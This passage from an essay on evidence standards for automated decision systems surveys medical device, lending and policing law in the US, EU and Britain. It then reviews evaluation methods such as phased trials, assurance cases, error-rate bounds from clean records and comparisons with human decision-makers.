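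IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, doesn't cover validation of the finished device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A team could therefore follow it fully and still build a model that predicts a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, as one model did. That model would meet its requirement if the requirement was to predict deaths in hospital records. The standard is still worth having, because poor testing contributed to the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

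Germany has a comparable rule for the mathematics behind scores. A company may use a score to decide whether to make a contract with someone only if a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method" shows that the data behind the score are relevant to the behaviour it predicts. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) quotes this rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked for the data behind her score, but SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. The regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking the rule.

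The German rule covers more than code, since a score based on irrelevant data would break it. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and logistic regression is a recognised method whether or not its estimates are calibrated. A lender that counted every late payment as a default could probably comply, even if most of the people it refused would have repaid in full.

### Evidence that a medical device works

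EU law requires a clinical evaluation of every medical device, and the maker has to keep it up to date. In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed that an evaluation of software should answer three questions:

- Is the program's output associated with the medical condition in question?
- Does the program process its input correctly and reliably?
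- Does its output achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients and setting?

Good code mainly helps a system process data correctly. An evaluator who asked what the model was for and where it would be used might have caught the asthma problem, but testing the model on old hospital records would not have revealed it.

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions about safety. The FDA can ask for performance tests, but it seldom requires a trial that measures whether patients end up healthier.

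In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described this route as focused on equivalence rather than safety. Small differences can also add up over several generations of devices. If each new program's cancer detection rate were two percentage points lower than its predecessor's, a gap that a small study could easily miss, the fifth successor's rate would be 10 points below the original's. In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the ancestry of FDA-cleared AI devices and found that more than a third descended from devices that didn't use AI.

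Makers of learned models often want to retrain them after they go on sale. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve such changes in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. For example, the maker of a program that detects eye disease could plan to retrain it for a new camera, and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 90% of cases in a fresh set of photographs. It could then release that version without another application. The 90% requirement is a rule about performance, but the maker runs the test, so the value of the result depends largely on whether the photographs resemble those that clinics will take.

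Some software that advises doctors needs no clearance at all. In 2016 Congress excluded programs from the definition of a device if they

- don't analyse medical images or signals,
- work from ordinary medical information,
- support a health professional's decision, and
- let her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 the FDA read this exclusion narrowly and generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. It relaxed this position in January 2026, and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The FDA therefore doesn't require proof that the exempt programs are accurate, on the theory that doctors can check their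 advice. This check is a weak safeguard if doctors tend to follow wrong advice, as the radiologists in several experiments did.

### What bank regulators ask about models

American bank regulators have long recommended checking credit models against what borrowers go on to do. From 2011 the main guidance was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2011) summarised validation as three tasks. Banks should evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They should monitor whether it keeps working as customers and markets change. They should also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened.

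SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", or critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. It warned that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be risky if a bank misuses it, for instance by applying it to a new kind of customer.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It keeps all of these elements, but regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

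The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 guidance said only "adverse consequences". The change may make little practical difference, since the harms listed in 2011 were also harms to the bank, such as losses and a damaged reputation. If a bank wrongly refuses a good borrower, the borrower's loss counts under neither version unless it also costs the bank money.

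Outcomes analysis might not reveal such refusals either, because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. SR 11-7 pointed out that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A lending department with few defaults has little reason to complain that its model is too strict.

The closest thing to a binding American requirement for evidence about credit scores is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. If a lender's scoring system uses an applicant's age to predict repayment, the lender must have developed and validated the system by accepted statistical methods, and must revalidate it periodically. Regulation B does not require this for systems that ignore age.

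### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026 Regulation B also had an "effects test", which examined the results of lenders' decisions whatever their intentions. Suppose a lender required applicants to have lived at the same address for at least two years, and 80% of one ethnic group met this condition but only 50% of another. The condition had to serve a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by a method with less unequal effects. The test didn't directly measure accuracy, but a lender would have had trouble defending a condition that didn't help predict default, so lenders had a reason to check whether theirs did.

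The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act doesn't recognise liability for unequal effects alone. An apparently neutral condition can still be unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The woman who fails the two-year condition would now have to show what the lender intended.

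The effects test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change. Two housing and community groups sued in May 2026, along with two companies that analyse lending data, one of which sells tools for finding bias in credit models. They argue that the Act's wording covers effects as well as intentions. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. People can still bring claims about unequal effects in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act; the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this Act allows such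 claims.

### What a lender owes the applicant

An American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored, but doesn't require them to be good reasons for refusing credit. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if the connection with repayment isn't clear.

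Lenders can choose the main reasons for a denial in more than one way. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 5 for time at her address. Applicants who only just passed averaged 35 and 22 points, so compared with them she fell further short on time at her address (by 17 points, against 15 for payment history). All applicants averaged 45 and 25, so compared with them she fell further short on payment history (by 25 points, against 20). The commentary accepts either method. The lender would probably list both factors, since a list of up to about four reasons is still useful.

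In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a later one about the sample forms that lenders use. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

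SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The referring court in Wiesbaden saw that SCHUFA then wouldn't have to explain its scores, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated them. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the ruling relied on a factual finding that a poor SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how lenders use a score, not on how accurate it is.

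The second ruling arose from a case in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

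The CJEU held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It might be better to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

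For example, a lender could tell the woman whose logistic regression score was 12% that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been 20% of her income instead of 30%, or if she had never missed a payment. She could then correct a mistaken record or pay off some debt. But she couldn't tell from this whether people like her default 12% of the time.

Britain kept the EU's rule on automated decisions after Brexit but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions solely by computer, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a clerk approving every output without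 looking shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't require organisations to show that their decisions are usually right.

### Courts and police

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS reoffending score, shows how a court can acknowledge missing evidence without requiring anyone to supply it. The state's highest court let judges consult the score, although its formula was secret, but required written warnings in any report that contains it. Among other things, judges must be told that

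- the maker hasn't disclosed how it weighs the factors,
- no study had yet checked the score on Wisconsin's population,
- some studies had asked whether it classifies too many minority defendants as high-risk, and
- the score needs constant monitoring as populations change.

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. These warnings are accurate and useful, but if nobody had tested COMPAS on defendants in Wisconsin, the court could have told the state to do so before using it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

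In Britain, the leading case on face recognition required police to look for evidence of bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned in two trials of live cameras. The police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They had also broken their duty under equality law by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. The maker had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police from checking for themselves.

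This duty applies to every force but sets no maximum rate of false matches. Despite the duty, British police searched the national database with software that returned false matches far more often for Black women than for white people. Britain has no statute specifically about police face recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, data protection and human rights law, and guidance from the College of Policing. The Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its policy on live face recognition cameras. The challenge concerned how much freedom the policy gave officers, not how often the software was right.

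The United States has no federal law specifically on police face recognition, and state rules vary. Washington state forbids police to treat a match as the only basis for probable cause, and requires suppliers to let others test their software. Virginia's law is one of the few that set a numerical accuracy standard. Since 2022, it has allowed police to use only software that achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant data set in NIST's tests, with "minimal" differences between demographic groups.

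Virginia's 98% figure measures how often a program finds people who are in the database, but protecting innocent people depends on how often it returns the wrong person. At its lowest tested threshold, the program behind Britain's national search found well over 98% of the people who were in the database, but it also returned the wrong person in about a third of searches for people who weren't. Virginia's condition about demographic groups might have ruled that program out, depending on what counts as minimal. Virginia also bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, which probably protects suspects better than the 98% requirement does.

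### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across all three sectors. Since February 2025 it has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, and has limited police use of live face recognition to a few serious purposes. It classes many other systems as high-risk, including credit scoring, some tools for predicting reoffending, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification.

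Much of what the Act requires of developers of high-risk systems concerns their working practices. They must manage risks, run a quality management system, keep technical documents and design the system so that it records its operation and people can oversee it. Other duties concern performance. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is for. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Developers must state that level in the instructions and monitor the system after selling it.

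The Act doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, whereas remote face identification can require an outside assessor. A developer could therefore document a mediocre credit model thoroughly, state its accuracy truthfully in the instructions and conclude that it complies. A bank that read the instructions would know how accurate the model was before buying it.

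These duties are not yet in force. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scores and police tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards for developers weren't ready.

### Open-source projects that make decisions

Anyone can now build a system of this kind from published models. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in fields chosen from the AI Act's description of high-risk uses. In 45 projects a model's output drove a decision, and in 36 of these the code had no step for a person to approve the decision. Sixteen of the 45 were in healthcare and five in finance. None came from the banking category, and the search had no category for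 policing.

Forty of the 45 processed the model's output before using it. Some put it into a standard format or checked it against expert rules, for example to avoid prescribing incompatible drugs. Others acted only when several models agreed or when the model's confidence was high enough. These steps can stop an impossible answer, but a plausible wrong one could easily get through.

Arshid and colleagues also found that 25 of the 45 projects may violate the terms of use of the models they contain. Fourteen used GPT models, whose terms forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The study is preliminary and includes 20 projects that only make recommendations. It also doesn't show whether anyone uses these programs on real patients or customers. The researchers slightly overstate the AI Act when they say it requires a human in the loop. People must be able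 to oversee a high-risk system, but they don't have to approve every output.

### Where a wrong system could pass

The rules for medicine require the most evidence about decisions, at least for software that counts as a medical device. The program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs probably would not count. When Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016, it also excluded software for administrative support, including "population health management" and the analysis of past claims to predict future use of care. The maker could have documented every line of the program and predicted costs accurately without the FDA asking whether the sickest patients got the highest scores.

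The rules for police and criminal courts require the least. Wisconsin let judges see a score that nobody had tested locally, provided it came with warnings, and English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the defence can raise doubts about it. The strictest rules on face recognition mostly limit what police may do with a match, which is sensible but leaves the quality of the match to the police.

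Lending lies in between, because large banks have both guidance and a financial interest in predicting default well. But the 2026 guidance excludes simple rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. A program that declines everyone who has moved house in the past year could fall outside it. That program could run without errors, and the bank could truthfully and lawfully write to a nurse who moved to be nearer her hospital that it refused her credit because of her "length of residence".

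## What evidence should be in hand before anyone relies on the decisions?

A bank, hospital or police force can demand more evidence than the law requires. Researchers have proposed several procedures for doing so, and most put the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell or use the system.

### Does the system work at all?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that somebody should show that a system works before anyone debates whether it is fair or transparent. In Michigan, software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

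Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 cases from a public database in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four kinds:

- impossible tasks, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal
- engineering failures, as in Idaho, where the state built a formula for disabled people's benefits from records so faulty that it had to throw out two-thirds of them
- failures in use, as in Las Vegas, where police ran almost half of one year's face searches on unsuitable pictures
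- false or exaggerated claims, such as those of a company whose "AI" bookkeeping was mostly the work of human accountants

Raji and colleagues criticize audits for often skipping the question of whether a product works. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly check that no group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. A program that chose at random among thousands of applicants would pass. Raji and colleagues also think complaints are easier to win when a product doesn't work, because consumer law already covers products that don't do what the seller claims. Buyers can protect themselves by writing performance requirements into the contract.

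People must decide what a system is for before they can settle whether it works, and that decision is partly ethical. The software that chose patients for extra care worked if its purpose was to predict costs, but not if it was meant to find the sickest patients. Raji and colleagues admit that functionality is hard to define, but they go too far when they call many predictive policing tools practically impossible. Nobody has complete records of crime, but police can compare forecasts of reported burglaries with later reports. And because Raji and colleagues selected failures, their cases can't show how common failure is.

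General-purpose AI makes the question harder. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that it is hard to say for certain what such a system can do, and that some faults may appear only in real use. A lender that wants a language model to assess applicants therefore needs evidence of how the model performs on loan applications, and can't rely on its general reputation.

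### Is it predicting the right thing?

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that using a system is justified only if it is valid (it predicts what people think it predicts), reliable (its results stay consistent over time and in different conditions) and in line with the values of the people it affects. They treat validity as a precondition for fairness, because equal error rates mean little if the system predicts the wrong outcome.

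They sketch a set of questions for developers, managers, front-line staff and members of the community to answer in writing. Their main example is a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate:

1. What is the decision, and what would make it a good one? Staff should send an investigator if a child is in danger now or at risk of harm later.
2. Does the recorded outcome match the one that matters? Staff should imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future. They would ask it whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency's records show only whether somebody reported the family again, or whether the agency removed the child from home. People report poor families more often whatever the real risk, and removals are recorded only for families that the agency investigated.
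3. Is there a plausible connection between the facts the program uses and the outcome? There is for an earlier finding of neglect.
4. Will the program meet the same kinds of people as those in its data? If a new law makes teachers report their suspicions, later calls to the hotline will differ from earlier ones.
5. What would a program add? It might summarise long files that staff have no time to read.

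The second question also covers whether the decision changes the outcome. An investigation can protect a child, so a family may look safe in the records only because somebody helped. Similarly, asthma looked protective in pneumonia patients because those with asthma received intensive care.

Coston and colleagues use questions rather than a yes-or-no checklist because they think a checklist encourages staff to ask whether they have completed every step instead of whether to use a program at all. They don't claim that good answers are enough to justify a system, and they had not yet tested the questions with practitioners when they wrote.

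### Four phases of testing

Once an organisation knows what a system should predict, it can start to test it. Spiegelhalter takes his four phases from drug development. Researchers first give a drug to a few people to see whether it is safe, then look for signs that it works and for the best dose, then compare it with existing treatment in a randomised trial, and finally watch for side effects after it goes on sale. His phases for algorithms are digital testing on stored cases, laboratory testing with users, field testing in controlled trials, and monitoring in routine use. They might require the following:

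| Phase | Loan model | Diagnostic tool | Face search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital testing | Later loans, including some that the lender approved at random | Scans from other hospitals, with confirmed diagnoses | Poor pictures of known people, some of them not in the database |
| Laboratory testing | Loan officers judge old applications with and without the score | Doctors read scans with and without the tool, including scans it gets wrong | Officers review the results of searches for people who aren't in the database |
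| Field testing | Random assignment of applications to the model or the usual method | Random assignment of patients or clinics | Random choice of which investigations get a search; a count of crimes solved and innocent people questioned |
| Routine use | Defaults, complaints and continued random approvals | Missed cases and faults after updates | A log of every search and what came of it |

The method that scores best in a digital test may have done so by luck. In Spiegelhalter's comparison of methods for predicting who survived the *Titanic*, a simple decision tree did best. But when he redrew the test passengers at random thousands of times, the tree came first in only 63% of the draws.

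Laboratory tests of a program can mislead if the developer picks the cases or the people it is compared with. In 2018 the British company Babylon published studies that compared its diagnostic program with doctors. Critics objected that the company had selected the cases and done no statistical tests, and that one doctor's poor performance had influenced the comparison.

Field tests can expose problems that have nothing to do with the algorithm. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a program that detected diabetic eye disease in stored photographs as accurately as specialists did. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections made the program reject images or time out.

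The results can also be better than expected. A trial with more than 3,000 participants tested the "heart age" calculator that had annoyed people by ignoring exercise. A year later, those told their heart age had reduced their risk more than those given an ordinary risk score, who had done better than those given neither.

Researchers have to choose carefully whether to randomise patients or whole clinics. A doctor who uses a program for half her patients may apply what she learns from it to the other half, which hides the program's effect. Randomising whole clinics avoids this. Researchers can also introduce the program at every clinic in random order, and compare the clinics that already have it with those still waiting. The Swedish mammography trial could randomise individual women because the program scored each scan separately.

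The comparison with drugs has limits. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, point out that what a medical program achieves depends on who uses it and where. A hospital may therefore have to repeat an early phase on its own patients, which Health Education England's *Evaluation and validation* calls local validation. The four phases also include little about purpose, which a framework from ITU (2023), a United Nations agency, addresses by starting with the problem to be solved and the intended benefits.

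### Putting the argument in writing

A supplier can give a hospital many test results that don't justify relying on its program. An assurance case is meant to prevent this by stating a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaking that claim into smaller ones, and giving the evidence for each. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is safe.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for systems that learn from data, which they developed at the University of York. Developers work through six stages:

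1. Decide what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn that into requirements that somebody can measure.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Build the model.
5. Verify that the model meets the requirements, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Install it and test the whole system.

Since the requirements serve as the specification, verification here includes testing how accurate the model is. Verifying the code is a much smaller job. Suppose an eye clinic wants a program to sort patients' photographs into urgent and routine cases. Its main claim is that the program is safe for this clinic, which depends on all five of these claims:

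| Claim | Evidence | Can verifying the code support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1% of urgent cases is acceptable | Doctors' judgement and the present staff's record | No |
| The test photographs resemble the clinic's own, and their labels are right | Checks on cameras, patients and labels | No |
| The model misses no more than 1% of urgent cases | Tests on unseen photographs | No |
| The clinic's computers run the tested model correctly and attach each result to the right patient | Code verification and tests of the installed system | Yes |
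| Patients marked urgent see a doctor in time | A trial at the clinic, then monitoring | No |

Faulty code could ruin the whole case, for instance by swapping two patients' results. But even with proof that the code is perfect, the clinic would still need other evidence for four claims.

The evidence for those claims is easy to get wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye photographs in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists had to settle on the labels by resolving their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that a proof of a network's stability under tiny changes to the pixels is little evidence of how it will perform in rain.

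AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, which the wider safety case must show. A developer could therefore complete all six stages for a program with the wrong purpose. People who write a safety case for their own product may also overlook its weaknesses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) tries to counter this with "defeaters", which are recorded objections to a claim. For the eye clinic, a defeater might be that its camera is older than any in the test. Outsiders can then see whether the supplier has answered the objection.

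### How long does a clean record have to be?

The clinic's claim about missed cases depends on counting errors. Suppose a program has handled n independent cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

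For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 cases without an error, the true rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and more if there are any:

| Errors found | Upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

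These figures apply to one group of people. If a hospital wants the same assurance for each of five age groups, it needs 3,000 error-free cases in each, or 15,000 altogether. If one of the groups makes up only 2% of its patients, it will have to wait for 150,000 patients to get 3,000 from that group.

A program's rate of missed diagnoses can be measured only in people who have the disease. Suppose six in every 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer. Showing that the program misses fewer than 1% of these cancers requires it to detect 300 without a miss, which means screening about 50,000 women.

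The cases also have to be independent, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. The test of Britain's face search program included 3,513 searches but only 401 volunteers. If a program has trouble with one person's face, it may fail on all her photographs, so the test supports a weaker conclusion than a test of 3,513 different people would.

### When the model or the people change

A long record belongs to one version of a program. If the supplier retrains it, a hospital can still get some use out of the old record by running both versions on the same patients. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree. So

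new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version's error rate is at most 0.1%, and the two versions disagree about 200 of 10,000 patients, or 2%. At first, the hospital can conclude only that the new version's error rate is probably no more than about 2.1%. If doctors then establish the right answer for those 200 patients, the hospital can estimate that rate much more precisely without rechecking the other 9,800.

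A program can become less accurate when it is used on different people, even if the program itself hasn't changed. The program that was right for 94% of patients under 80 and 54% of older ones was right 90% of the time overall, with one patient in ten over 80. At a hospital where four in ten are over 80, it would be right only 78% of the time (0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 54%).

This calculation works only if the accuracy for each age group stays the same, which it may not. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. Hospitals admit different patients to intensive care depending on how many beds are free, so a 70-year-old admitted during a surge may be much sicker than one admitted in a quiet month. Adjusting for age would not reveal that difference, so the hospital has to test the model again on recent patients.

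### Better than what?

An error rate is good or bad only by comparison with what would happen otherwise. A lender considering a model could compare it with its loan officers, with a simple rule or with lending to everybody. Here are some invented results for the same 1,000 applicants, with a wrongful refusal costing 1 and a default costing 9:

| Who or what decides | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters accepted | Cost of errors |
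|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 180 | 30 | 450 |
| A rule with two facts | 210 | 30 | 480 |
| Loan officers | 240 | 40 | 600 |
| Nobody: everyone gets a loan | 0 | 100 | 900 |

Compared with the loan officers, the rule saves 120 and the model saves 150, so the model saves only 30 more than the rule. The supplier will naturally quote the 150, but the lender should use the rule if the model costs more than 30 to buy, test and explain.

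The option of making no decision is easy to forget. For example, a court that sends every defendant a reminder may have much less need to predict who will miss a hearing.

The result of comparing a program with people also depends on which people are chosen. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test in which eight specialists and a program judged the same eye patients. The program classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. Because specialists vary, a program could do better than some and worse than others. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared medical image programs with clinicians. The median number of experts was four, which is too few to show how a particular hospital's staff would do.

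Proving a small improvement takes many cases. For example, a trial needs about 6,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%.

### Higher stakes, more evidence

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the errors do, by the same arithmetic as the lender's threshold. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct output does good, the error rate must be below 10%, and about 30 cases without a mistake would show that. If an error does 999 times as much harm, the rate must be below 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 such cases. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the harm.

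The evidence for a program can therefore be enough for one use but not for another. For example, a face match might justify checking where someone was, but not arresting them.

Errors that people can reverse do less harm and are easier to notice. A customer whose bank blocks a legitimate card payment will phone within minutes, and the bank can release the money. Nobody can undo a surgeon's cut or the months a defendant spent in jail. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of programs that identify anatomy during gallbladder surgery, says the evidence should get stronger the closer a program's output comes to an irreversible act. It recommends testing a version that no longer changes at new hospitals and on later patients, then running it without showing surgeons the output, then trying it in small live studies,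 and only then comparing it with ordinary surgery.

In a silent trial, the program makes predictions about real people, but nobody acts on the predictions. Such a trial is almost always fair, because a mistake doesn't affect anyone's treatment or loan. However, it can't show how staff will respond to the program or whether anyone will be better off.

A live trial needs more justification. It is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows which method is better, a person can step in, and the organisers have decided beforehand what results would make them stop. A lender that approves some risky applicants at random could keep the loans small and write off the debts of those who can't repay. Police could test a face search on old cases in which other evidence has since identified the culprit, since it would be unfair to test it by arresting the people it picks out. However, those cases may have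 better pictures than most.

### The cost of waiting

Good evidence takes time and money. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. In February 2025 the British government announced a similar trial, EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and £11 million of public money. Few companies or hospitals could organise a trial that large, even though it costs only about £16 a woman. Assurance cases also take a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence that the method requires.

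Critics of such requirements object that people suffer while they wait for useful systems. The strength of this objection depends on how much is already known. Suppose a program will either save 20 lives a year or cause 20 extra deaths, and a hospital group could adopt it everywhere at once or use it for half its patients in a two-year trial. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected net number of lives saved during those two years is zero either way, but the group would learn whether to use the program afterwards only if it ran the trial.

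Suppose the group is 90% sure that the program helps. Adopting it at once saves 32 lives on average over the two years (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40), and the trial saves 16. After the trial, the group can drop the program if it turns out to be harmful, which saves two lives a year on average, so the trial would take eight years to make up for the 16 lives lost by waiting. This assumes that nobody would discover the harm without a trial, which is realistic when patients are dying anyway and no one can tell which deaths the program caused.

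Several proposals would make the evidence cheaper to gather. Guo, Ashrafian and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges for the evaluation of digital health solutions*, call for faster and less costly methods. O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence generation for digital health technologies*, recommend clinical simulation, in which staff try a product in a realistic imitation of their work before anyone uses it on patients. Simulation could reveal a confusing screen or a tendency among staff to follow wrong advice, but it could not show whether patients live longer. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* discusses platform trials, which keep running so that researchers can add new treatments, or new versions of a program, without starting a new trial.

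Epic's sepsis model shows how waiting for an independent test can do harm. The test of the improved version appeared four years after its release, and a hospital that kept the old version until then would have used a worse model for those years. Rather than wait or trust the company, the hospital could have run the new version silently beside the old one, compared both versions' predictions with its own patients' outcomes, and switched once it had seen enough cases.
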